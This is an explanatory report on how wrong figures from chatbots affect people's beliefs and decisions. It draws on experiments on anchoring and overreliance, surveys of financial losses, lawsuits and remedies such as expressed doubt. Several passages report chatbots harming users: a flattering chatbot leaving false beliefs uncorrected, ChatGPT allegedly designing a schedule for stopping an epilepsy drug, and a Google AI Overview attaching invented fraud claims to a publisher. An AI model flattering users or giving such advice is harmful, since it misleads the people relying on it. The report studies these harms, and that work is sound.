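Rounding wouldn't remove a number's influence in any case. In another of their experiments, Zhang and Schwarz asked students to guess the shooting percentage of a basketball player ranked 108th in the league. Students given no other information guessed 42% on average. The average was 34.0% among those who first read that the fifth-ranked player scored on 50% of his shots, and 32.5% among those who read 50.2%. The extra digit made no real difference, but seeing either number lowered the guesses a lot. A chatbot that says a 900-calorie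 curry has "about 700 calories" can still lower a guess that would otherwise have been good.

### Advice about investments

Research on AI financial advisers also examines whether people notice bad advice, though it measures which stocks they choose, not whether they believe particular figures. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people from a university and had them play invented investors, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. Participants discussed four companies with an AI adviser, then ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each.

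The researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.11 with a general adviser and 0.31 with one that had first interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences. When the interviewing adviser had identified most of the preferences, the correlation was 0.48, but when it hadn't, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to favour the wrong companies.

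Participants barely noticed the difference between the general adviser and the personalised one. They rated both 5.69 out of 7 on average for knowledge of the stocks, and their ratings for trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. The only clear difference was that they thought the personalised adviser gave them more of the financial knowledge they needed.

A second group compared an adviser with an extroverted manner to one with a conscientious manner. The extroverted adviser led to worse rankings (a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.26), but people were more willing to use it (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9).

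These results are suggestive at best. After exclusions, each comparison had only about 30 people, and the gap between 0.11 and 0.31 could be due to chance. If the two advisers were really about equally good, people were right to rate them equally. Participants had to guess what an invented investor would want, and all the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers supplied the share prices and company results, and they didn't test whether anyone would notice a wrong figure.

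### When people ignore good figures

People can also trust a good estimate too little, an error that gets less attention but can do just as much harm. Logg and colleagues explain that people who receive a numerical estimate from one other person generally move only 30% to 35% of the way towards it, although going halfway would usually make them more accurate. They seem to overvalue their own first guess. The better the advice, the more accuracy they lose this way, and current models estimate some everyday figures well. A dieter with two clear photographs of a meal will probably be further from the truth if they trust a rough guess instead of a good model's estimate.

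In a later experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate. A nutritionist or an accountant might likewise dismiss a correct figure from a chatbot, but the experiment didn't test that.

People can also lose trust too quickly. Logg and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake then preferred a human forecaster, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. People who hadn't seen a mistake chose the algorithm more often than the human. Chatbot users will notice only some kinds of mistake. Someone who tries to open a savings account that doesn't exist soon finds out, but someone who gets a wrong calorie count may never learn the true figure. Users could therefore lose trust because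 of errors that are easy to discover, while many other errors don't affect their trust.

People may be more cautious about health. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation for surgery more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics. Such caution is sensible if it leads them to check an insulin dose, but it doesn't show that they can tell which medical answers are wrong.

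*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but more likely to when it was right. Some people missed the correct answer because they doubted it. General advice to trust chatbots less would therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones.

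Specialists seem to overestimate how much people distrust advice from algorithms. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict how people would respond to advice from a person or an algorithm on whether two strangers would be attracted to each other. The researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice, but the participants had given more weight to the algorithm's.

### Who is more likely to accept a wrong figure?

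People who enjoy thinking hard seem less easily misled. Shaw and Nave found that participants were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers without scrutiny if they trusted AI more, liked effortful thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that liking effortful thinking less was the trait most clearly linked to being persuaded. In *The Decision to Verify*, digital literacy helped people find the right answer after a misleading one.

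Careful thinkers don't necessarily avoid AI, though. *Who resists algorithmic advice?*, which combines four studies of 2,450 people, found that those who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to seek advice from an algorithm, partly because they expected it to be more accurate. The two findings are compatible if such people consult AI more often but also check its answers more carefully.

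There is less evidence on numeracy. In the weight-guessing experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers relied slightly more on the algorithm. The correlation was 0.21, which explains about 4% of the variation between people in how much they relied on it. The algorithm's advice was nearly perfect, so the experiment can't show whether numerate people are better at rejecting a wrong figure. They may have an advantage with ranges and probabilities, which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* says people with low numeracy can misinterpret.

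In the same experiment, age made no difference to how much people relied on the algorithm. But half of the participants were 28 or younger, so the result is weak evidence about how a 75-year-old with a question about pensions would behave. Regular use of chatbots may not teach people when to doubt them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to reduce overreliance, found no significant link between how much people used language models and how far they followed a model's numerical advice.

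## Does a wrong number change what people think and do?

A wrong figure does harm only if somebody believes it, uses it in a decision and doesn't find out in time. Take some invented percentages. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are materially wrong, people believe 80% of those, 25% of the believed errors affect a decision, and half of these go unnoticed until it is too late. Then 2% of all answers do harm (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5). The real percentages depend on each other. For example, people may check more carefully before an important decision, so multiplying general averages could overstate the harm.

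Researchers have tested the accuracy of chatbots' figures extensively and shown that people readily accept wrong answers. The experiment on SUVs also measured what people chose after seeing a wrong figure. Everyone who saw the wrong cargo space chose the wrong car, and nobody searched again. But the purchase was imaginary and the whole task took minutes. No published experiment appears to have given people a wrong figure from a chatbot, such as a calorie count or income rank, and then followed what they believed or did over the next days or weeks.

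The closest chatbot experiments are about statements or explanations. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people gave their views before and after reading an AI's response. On fact-checking questions, their views moved towards the extremes of the scale, so the response affected how sure they were. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots, one of which tended to flatter and agree with users more than the other. The less agreeable chatbot changed more of people's wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. A chatbot can therefore do harm by leaving a mistake uncorrected, as ChatGPT and Copilot did with the £25,000 ISA allowance.

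The best evidence on effects that last longer than one sitting comes from experiments with fitness trackers and electricity meters. A survey of incomes shows what people do when they learn their rank. None of these studies involved a chatbot.

### Falsely low step counts

Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, lent Apple Watches to adults on the US West Coast for five weeks. The watches showed no step count in the first week. After that, one group saw its true count, another saw a count 40% too low and another saw a count 40% too high. A fourth group saw its true count and had lessons on thinking positively about its activity. The results cover 162 people, about 40 in each group, who believed the counts were accurate. The researchers excluded anyone who had guessed that counts were being altered.

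The table shows average changes over the experiment. Arterial pressure here means a person's average blood pressure over a heartbeat.

| Measure | True count | 40% too low | 40% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own activity (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Resting heart rate (beats a minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 |
| Arterial pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
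| Actual steps a day | +211 | 0 | −275 |

People who saw the low count came to think of their activity as less healthy. They also reported eating more fatty food and less fresh produce, and their self-esteem fell slightly. The amount they walked didn't change.

The effects were small, and Zahrt and colleagues call all their results preliminary. They compared the groups on 18 measures without adjusting for the number of tests, and the results for heart rate and blood pressure were barely statistically significant. Discouragement is an especially doubtful explanation for the rise in heart rate, because it rose almost as much in people who saw a flattering count.

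The groups' ratings also differed before they saw any figures. Those given the falsely low count rated their activity at 3.73 before and 3.57 afterwards, while those given the true count went from 3.18 to 3.47. The group with the false figures therefore still rated its activity slightly higher at the end, and part of the difference in how the ratings changed may be a drift back towards the average.

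The inflated count had little effect on most measures. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that people see 7,000 and 9,800 steps as much the same, since both are just short of the popular target of 10,000, but see 4,200 as low. If so, the harm from a wrong figure depends on both the size of the error and whether it moves the figure past a threshold the person cares about.

A watch displays its number all day for weeks, while a chatbot may give a figure only once, but a chatbot can also compare the user with other people. Zahrt and colleagues cite research on three national samples in which people who thought they were less active than others their age had up to a 72% higher risk of death over the next 21 years, even after the researchers adjusted for actual activity. This doesn't show that the belief shortened anyone's life, because people in poor health often have good reason to feel less active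 than their peers. But a chatbot would encourage the same belief if it told a fairly typical walker that three-quarters of people walk more.

### Learning one's place in the income distribution

*Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) describes a survey in which interviewers visited 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires in March 2009. They asked how many of Argentina's 10 million households had a lower income than the respondent's. Only about 15% of respondents placed themselves in the correct tenth of the distribution. The poorest fifth placed themselves about three tenths too high on average, and the richest fifth about three tenths too low. People seemed to judge the whole country by their own neighbourhood.

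The interviewers then told a random group of respondents where they really stood. Afterwards they asked everyone whether the government should help the poor with money, food or a job.

People who had thought they were richer than they were became more supportive of such help, but the rise was clear only after the researchers adjusted for income, education and similar characteristics. With the adjustment, support rose by 7 percentage points per kind of help, as if about one person in five had come to support one more of the three. Without it, the rise was 3 points, which could be chance. Such adjustments shouldn't change the estimate much in a randomised experiment, so this difference is a reason for caution. Among people who had overrated themselves by more than one tenth, the rise was clear with or without the adjustment.

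People who had thought they were poorer than they were didn't detectably change their views. This matters for chatbots because the models in the 2024 percentile test often overestimated the percentiles of values in long-tailed distributions. If the Argentine pattern holds elsewhere, overstating a household's rank may do little to its political views, while understating it could increase the household's support for help to the poor.

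That is a guess based on an experiment that used true figures, in a city where cash payments to poor families were a current political issue. The interviewers also asked their questions within minutes of giving the news, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

### Electricity and the average household

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, measured how people responded over several weeks to a comparison with their neighbours. They read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and left notes on the doors with each household's own daily use, the neighbourhood's average and some tips for saving energy. Half of the households also got a hand-drawn face, happy if they had used less than average and sad if they had used more.

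Among households that got only the numbers, heavy users cut their consumption from 21.47 to 20.25 kilowatt-hours a day. Light users increased theirs from 10.38 to 11.27, about 9%, and were still using more over the following weeks. The numbers were true and meant to save energy, but they apparently led these households to use more. Light users who also got a happy face barely changed their consumption, so the sign of approval apparently prevented the increase.

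Every household got a note, so there was no comparison group without one. Light users might have used more anyway, because an unusually low reading tends to be followed by a more normal one. The households with happy faces are the best check on this, since the researchers assigned the faces at random. In the first week after the notes, light users without a face increased their consumption by 0.65 kilowatt-hours more than those with one. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that this gap could be due to chance. By the later readings, the gap had grown to 0.88 kilowatt-hours, which is less likely to be due to chance but still not overwhelming evidence.

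The experiment makes chatbot errors about averages look more important. Households in the neighbourhood used about 15 kilowatt-hours a day on average, so one that used 16 was slightly above average and had a reason to cut back. If a chatbot gave the average as 20, perhaps because it used figures for larger houses, the same household would seem to be well below average and might see no reason to cut back, even though its own figure was correct.

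### Anchoring

A number can also influence people who don't believe it. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later estimates, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely replicated findings about human decisions. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

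Researchers often express the strength of the pull as an index, which divides the gap between the guesses by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the guesses moved as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a common explanation for anchoring, that people quickly settle near the first number, then make an effort to move away from it but tend to stop too soon.

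The people in the 1974 experiment had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to Africa, but it still pulled their guesses. So a chatbot's figure may still influence users after they learn it was wrong. Suppose a chatbot says a curry has 500 calories, and the user later learns that this was for a smaller portion and guesses again. If the pull were as strong as in the experiment, the new guess would be about 144 calories lower than if the chatbot had first said 900 (0.36 × 400). Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbot figures that people later learned were wrong, so the experiment gives reason to doubt that corrections fully work but doesn't show how far they fall short.

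*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* cites research showing that language models are prone to anchoring too. Someone who types "this is about 400 calories, isn't it?" may therefore pull the chatbot's estimate towards 400 and then mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

### How many people say they have lost money?

In a widely quoted 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, which offers professional services online, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice (PBS News, *Take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt*, 2026).

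Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) adds that only 20% of people had acted on financial advice from AI. If both percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, about 95% of the people who acted on the advice lost money, which is hard to believe. The 19% may cover only people who had acted, in which case about 4% of adults had lost $100 or more. In a Harris Poll described in NerdWallet's *Using AI for Personal Finances*, 29% of the Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it had hurt their finances and 39% said it had helped, which makes the 4% figure more plausible.

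The respondents in Pearl's survey decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and Pearl didn't ask how they had lost the money. Someone who bought shares on a chatbot's suggestion just before the market fell could count that as a loss even if the advice was sensible and contained no wrong figure. The survey also depended on people's memories. Pearl has an interest in the result, because it promotes AI answers checked by human experts. In *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI*, a press release about a 2025 Pearl survey, Pearl's chief executive urges businesses to adopt "human-validated AI".

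Other surveys have similar problems. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) counts health scares and damaged relationships as well as lost money, and it comes from a price comparison service. Its more useful finding is that 18% of people had made a personal decision based on a chatbot's answer without getting a second opinion, which is one of the main ways to catch an error.

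According to the headline of Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025), four in five of these younger users said the advice had helped, while over half had made a bad decision. If both figures describe the same group, at least three in ten of its members reported both. Some people evidently experience both harm and benefit, so counting those with one bad experience doesn't show whether chatbots leave users worse off overall.

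*Financial Experts Urge Caution* (Gibson, 2025) reports a CFP Board survey in which 57% of Americans regretted financial decisions they had made after trusting online guidance of any kind, not only from chatbots.

These surveys can count only the errors that people noticed. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, an article by a finance professor, describes an imaginary user called Suzy who asks about retirement. The answer overlooks her younger spouse's poor health and a rise in her Medicare premiums two years later. She may never discover either mistake, and a survey would then record her as a satisfied user. So the surveys may miss some losses caused by wrong figures and include others that had different causes, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

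### Cases that turn on a number

The closest thing to a documented case is a lawsuit that a couple filed against OpenAI in California in October 2026, after the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. The complaint says she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports the allegation that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing it. No court has yet tested whether the reduction contributed to her death.

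The main allegation is about more than a wrong number, because even a correctly calculated schedule of doses would be dangerous for someone who needed to stay on the drug. She had also relied on ChatGPT heavily for a long time. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so her use was very different from asking one question about a dose.

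Other reported cases have less to do with wrong numbers. In July 2026, a Florida man's lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice had nearly killed him. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes the case as an accusation of practising medicine without a licence. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning, but his mistake didn't depend on a figure. None of these cases shows that a single wrong calorie count, reference range or percentile injured someone.

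*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which retells the bromide case, argues that we should expect few known cases even if the harm is common. A doctor's bad advice is recorded in the patient's notes. If a drug harms someone, a doctor can file a report, and enough reports reveal a pattern. A conversation with a chatbot leaves no such record outside the company that runs it. The doctors in the bromide case learned that the patient had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to tell them, and they never saw the conversation.

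Users may not report the harm because they don't know about it. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may get a late diagnosis months afterwards and never connect it to the chatbot's answer. DeVerna and colleagues add that this is especially likely among people with little access to health care, because fewer doctors and researchers follow what happens to them.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a lack of recorded harm as proof of safety. But it can't establish that the hidden harm is large, since a small amount of harm would also leave few records. It also overstates how much of the evidence disappears. Users can often reread and save their conversations, and in the epilepsy case somebody was able to count the messages. The larger problem is that nobody collects such conversations and compares them with what happened to the users.

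### The same error for everyone, or a different one for each person

A doctor with an outdated figure can mislead only their own patients, but a popular chatbot can give the same wrong figure to millions of people. DeVerna and colleagues call this "error at scale". They add that answers vary with the company, the model and the wording of the question, so users often get different errors.

The difference between independent and shared errors is large across a population. Suppose a million people ask about the same 600-calorie sandwich, and each answer is typically off by 100 calories in a random direction. The average of all the answers will be off by about 100 / √1,000,000, or 0.1 calories. If every answer also leaves out 90 calories of mayonnaise, the average will be about 90 calories too low however many people ask. Even weakly correlated errors don't cancel well. If the correlation between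 any two people's errors is only 0.1, the average will typically be off by about 100 × √0.1, or 32 calories.

When chatbots' errors cancel out across users, they have less effect on results that depend on everyone's choices together, such as electricity demand, support for a policy or a country's total savings, but each of those users still has a wrong figure. If chatbots overstated investment returns to some people and understated them to others, some would save too little and others too much. If they overstated returns to everyone, a whole generation could reach retirement with too little money.

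Errors in everyday figures seem to be partly random and partly shared across chatbots. Diabettech's estimates for one plate of paella varied enormously, but seven of the eight newer models in Li's study overestimated carbohydrate. In the ORCA test, different companies' chatbots also tended to fail on the same sums. Having people use different chatbots would therefore reduce the shared error less than one might hope.

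Shared errors are at least easier to find and fix. A charity could notice the misleading summary about liver tests because anyone who made the same search was likely to see something similar, and Google could then withdraw it for everybody. An error that appears in one conversation but not the next is harder to catch because fewer people see it. DeVerna and colleagues note that a change to how a model answers takes effect for every question at once, but this also applies to changes that make the answers worse.

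### Compared with what people would have guessed

A wrong figure can still leave someone better informed. If a household is at the 30th percentile for income and believes it is at the 60th, an answer of "40th" is wrong by 10 points but removes two-thirds of the error. In Buenos Aires, over half of respondents misplaced themselves by roughly 20 percentile points or more. The best models in the 2024 percentile test were off by about 11 points on finance questions. The two results come from different countries and use different measures, but they suggest that many people would learn something even from a rather inaccurate chatbot.

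Accurate figures can also do good. In the experiment by Zahrt and colleagues, people who saw their true step count for the first time came to see their activity as healthier than they had thought. They reported better mental health and diet, but also a slight decline in their ability to carry out everyday activities. The participants walked more than the average American, so accurate counts may be less encouraging for other people.

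There is also some evidence that chatbots and similar systems can help. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that people who could follow an AI bot in an experimental network moved closer to the truth than people in a network without one. They also tended to follow other people with more accurate beliefs. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) reports that in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, people who followed GPT-5.2's advice ended up with more savings than if they hadn't. Both results depend on the advice being good on the whole. A bot that was wrong could presumably move people in the network away from the truth.

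Average accuracy is a good enough measure when errors are about as likely to help as to harm, but not when a rare large error is much worse than many small ones. Suppose a person with diabetes always misjudges the carbohydrate in a meal by 15 grams, while a chatbot misses by 5 grams in 95% of meals and by 60 grams in the other 5%. The chatbot's average error is 7.75 grams, about half the person's. Someone counting calories would do well to switch to the chatbot, because one very wrong answer matters little over a month. But if the person with diabetes takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams and eats three meals a day, switching would replace a steady error of 1.5 units with one that is usually half a unit but reaches 6 units about once a week.

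## What reduces the risk, and who is responsible?

A good remedy for wrong figures helps people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Simply lowering trust can make things worse. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 figures, of which 85 are right, and the person accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. If a warning halves both rates, the person accepts about 7 fewer wrong figures but also about 38 fewer right ones.

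### Admitting doubt

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot's answer to include a warning that it may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot and were wrong for four of the eight questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

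| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When chatbots expressed doubt in the first person, people rejected more of the wrong answers and still accepted the right ones. Impersonal doubt led to a smaller improvement, which could be due to chance.

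People who saw no AI answers did best overall and were also faster. About 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. But their advantage depended on the AI being wrong half the time. If it had been right on 90% of the questions and people had behaved the same way, those who saw answers that expressed doubt in the first person would have got about 86% right, compared with about 77% for the group without AI.

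The researchers added the expressions of doubt at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not.

Random doubt is a poor policy for a chatbot that is usually right, though. In the impersonal group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the average effect of doubt is

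15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

which is above zero only if p is below about 0.57. At 90% accuracy, the doubt would cost people about 9 points. The estimates behind this sum come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A chatbot needs to express doubt mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong. Models have some of the information needed for this, because their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their wording does.

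Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5) than those who saw no doubt (3.25). Impersonal wording did not reduce willingness in this way. A company that chose its wording by how much users liked it would probably reject the first-person version, despite its being more effective.

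### Explanations and links

Most chatbots explain their answers, and many add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, tested both features on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

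Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose from 67% to 78% for right answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones. Links alone raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. With both an explanation and links, people agreed with 80% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones, so adding an explanation removed most of the links' protection against wrong answers.

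Even with links alone, people got only about 53% of the questions right, hardly better than tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so the score is a poor guide to everyday use. A more general problem is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were offered links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful. These links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the references chatbots give.

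Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Anyone could have found the error by dividing one number by the other. People agreed with the self-contradicting answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three explanations had a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

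Software that checked a reply's totals and percentages against its other figures would catch arithmetic errors before users saw them. It would also have caught the error in the savings plan in OpenAI's product announcement, where the promised savings were roughly twice what the plan's own spending figures supported. It couldn't catch a figure that is wrong but consistent with the rest of the reply, such as last year's pension limit.

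### Warnings about an estimate

Unlike these two experiments, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* asked people for numbers. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, which held 403 and 856. They answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers chose advice that ranged from far too low to far too high.

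One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw the steps of the calculation but not the final number, so they had to work it out themselves.

The table shows the results for the jars. Here, people "followed" advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. The last column shows the share of helpful advice people followed divided by the share of harmful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they followed both equally often.

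| Version of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Resisted harmful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| With a reminder | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| With highlighting | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
| Without the final number | 45% | 55% | 1.01 |

None of the changes clearly improved the ratio. Leaving out the final number protected people most from harmful advice, but it also made them follow helpful advice much less often. Measuring only overreliance would have made this version look like a success.

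The reminder worked better on the logic questions. People followed 71% of the helpful advice instead of 66%, and resisted 56% of the harmful advice instead of 44%. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which was statistically significant at the 5% level. But the researchers ran twelve tests on this ratio without adjusting for multiple testing. If the tests were independent and no remedy worked, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but the evidence for the reminder is weak. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

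Judging the advice better would have helped people a great deal. Their estimates were off by 46% on average before the advice and 47% after it, because bad advice was as common as good. If people had always kept whichever number was closer to the truth, the average error would have been 29%.

The jars also help explain why warnings worked better elsewhere. People answering medical questions could search the internet when an answer expressed doubt, and the colour warnings helped car shoppers because they could search again. Nobody could look up the number of beans in a jar. A warning gives people a reason to check an answer, but it helps little if they have nothing to check it against. An answer about a pension limit should therefore link to the government's page, and an answer about a meal should name the ingredient that could change the total most, such as the oil in a curry.

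### Numbers or words?

A chatbot can express doubt about the calories in a curry with a range, such as "500 to 900 calories", or with words, such as "this is a rough estimate". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) explains that numbers are more precise, but people with weak numeracy often misread them. Words are easier to understand, but people interpret the same word very differently. The experiments with the IPCC's terms suggest using both, since readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

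Words also help only if the model chooses suitable ones. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models lists of probabilities like those a program for predicting floods or cancer might produce. They asked each model to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They then checked whether each model chose the same phrases when given the same list again, and whether its phrases rose and fell with the numbers.

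Most models were fairly consistent but matched the phrases to the numbers poorly. GPT-5.4 was an exception for likelihood, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but it scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help.

The low scores for certainty are partly a result of the test. All the lists described fairly precise predictions, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so a phrase like "completely uncertain" would never have fitted well, yet the scoring marked down models that didn't use all seven phrases. Scoring the phrases against the actual spread of the probabilities raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Most of the other models were much smaller than those behind popular chatbots. A strong model can probably turn a 20% chance into "unlikely"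 quite reliably, but is much less reliable at describing how certain that estimate is.

People can also confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its top category, which is for things that strong evidence shows can cause cancer. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe the widespread alarm that followed, largely because the announcement didn't make clear that the category describes the evidence, not the size of the risk. Suppose a food raises someone's lifetime risk of a disease from 5 in 100 to 6 in 100 (invented figures). Scientists could be almost certain of this increase even though it is small. A chatbot should give both risks and then describe the evidence in a separate sentence.

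For everyday quantities, a range is usually more useful than a phrase like "somewhat uncertain" because it is in the units that the person will use. Someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate can see that "40 to 70 grams" means a difference of 3 units. But models' ranges are usually much too narrow, and a range that is too narrow can be as misleading as a single figure. Developers can measure this problem on questions with known answers and widen the ranges before users see them.

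### One answer, rewritten

Suppose someone asks whether 6,000 steps a day is normal and gets this invented reply:

> You are at the 24th percentile for daily steps, so 76% of people walk more than you. You should try to be more active.

The percentile is correct for one group of Fitbit users. The reply doesn't mention that group, and it gives advice based on a comparison that may not suit the user. Here is a better version:

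> Yes, 6,000 steps a day is fairly normal. Among Americans who wear Fitbits, it falls between about the 24th and 38th percentiles, depending on the study. People who own trackers may walk more than others, so you could rank higher among all adults. If you tell me your age and sex, I can look for a closer comparison.

The range shows how much the answer depends on the comparison group. From the sentence about tracker owners, the user learns what the reply assumes and in which direction that assumption could be wrong. This information is in the reply itself, so the many people who never open a link will still see it.

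The last sentence allows the chatbot to use tools next. Suppose the user replies that she is a 67-year-old woman, and a search finds that women her age average 5,500 steps with a standard deviation of 2,500 (invented figures). A program can then calculate that she is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 58th percentile if step counts follow a bell curve. The chatbot can now tell her that she walks slightly more than average for her age, whereas the first reply made her seem inactive.

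A chatbot should ask a question before answering when the user's reply could change the result enough to matter. In other cases, it can answer at once and state its assumptions, because asking questions every time would be tiresome and often pointless. In the Indian tax example, the sentence "This assumes you have made no other long-term gains on shares this year" would have alerted the investor to a 43% higher tax bill.

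No experiment has tested this rewritten reply on users, and a longer reply isn't necessarily better. Each sentence should help the user judge whether the figure applies to them.

### Who is liable for a false answer?

A company can correct a wrong figure for everyone before users see it, while users can check it only afterwards. So far, companies have often acted only after someone else found the problem, as Google did when it removed its summaries about liver tests.

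A court in Munich has taken a stricter view of a company's duties, in a case about false claims rather than wrong figures. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" could see an AI Overview that associated the firm with fraud. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The Overview confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and none of the pages it linked to connected the publisher with them.

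The publisher and a related company complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. The Overview eventually changed, and a later version warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued in court that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected both arguments on May 28. They held that the Overview was Google's own statement because Google's AI had assessed the search results, summarised them in its own words and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

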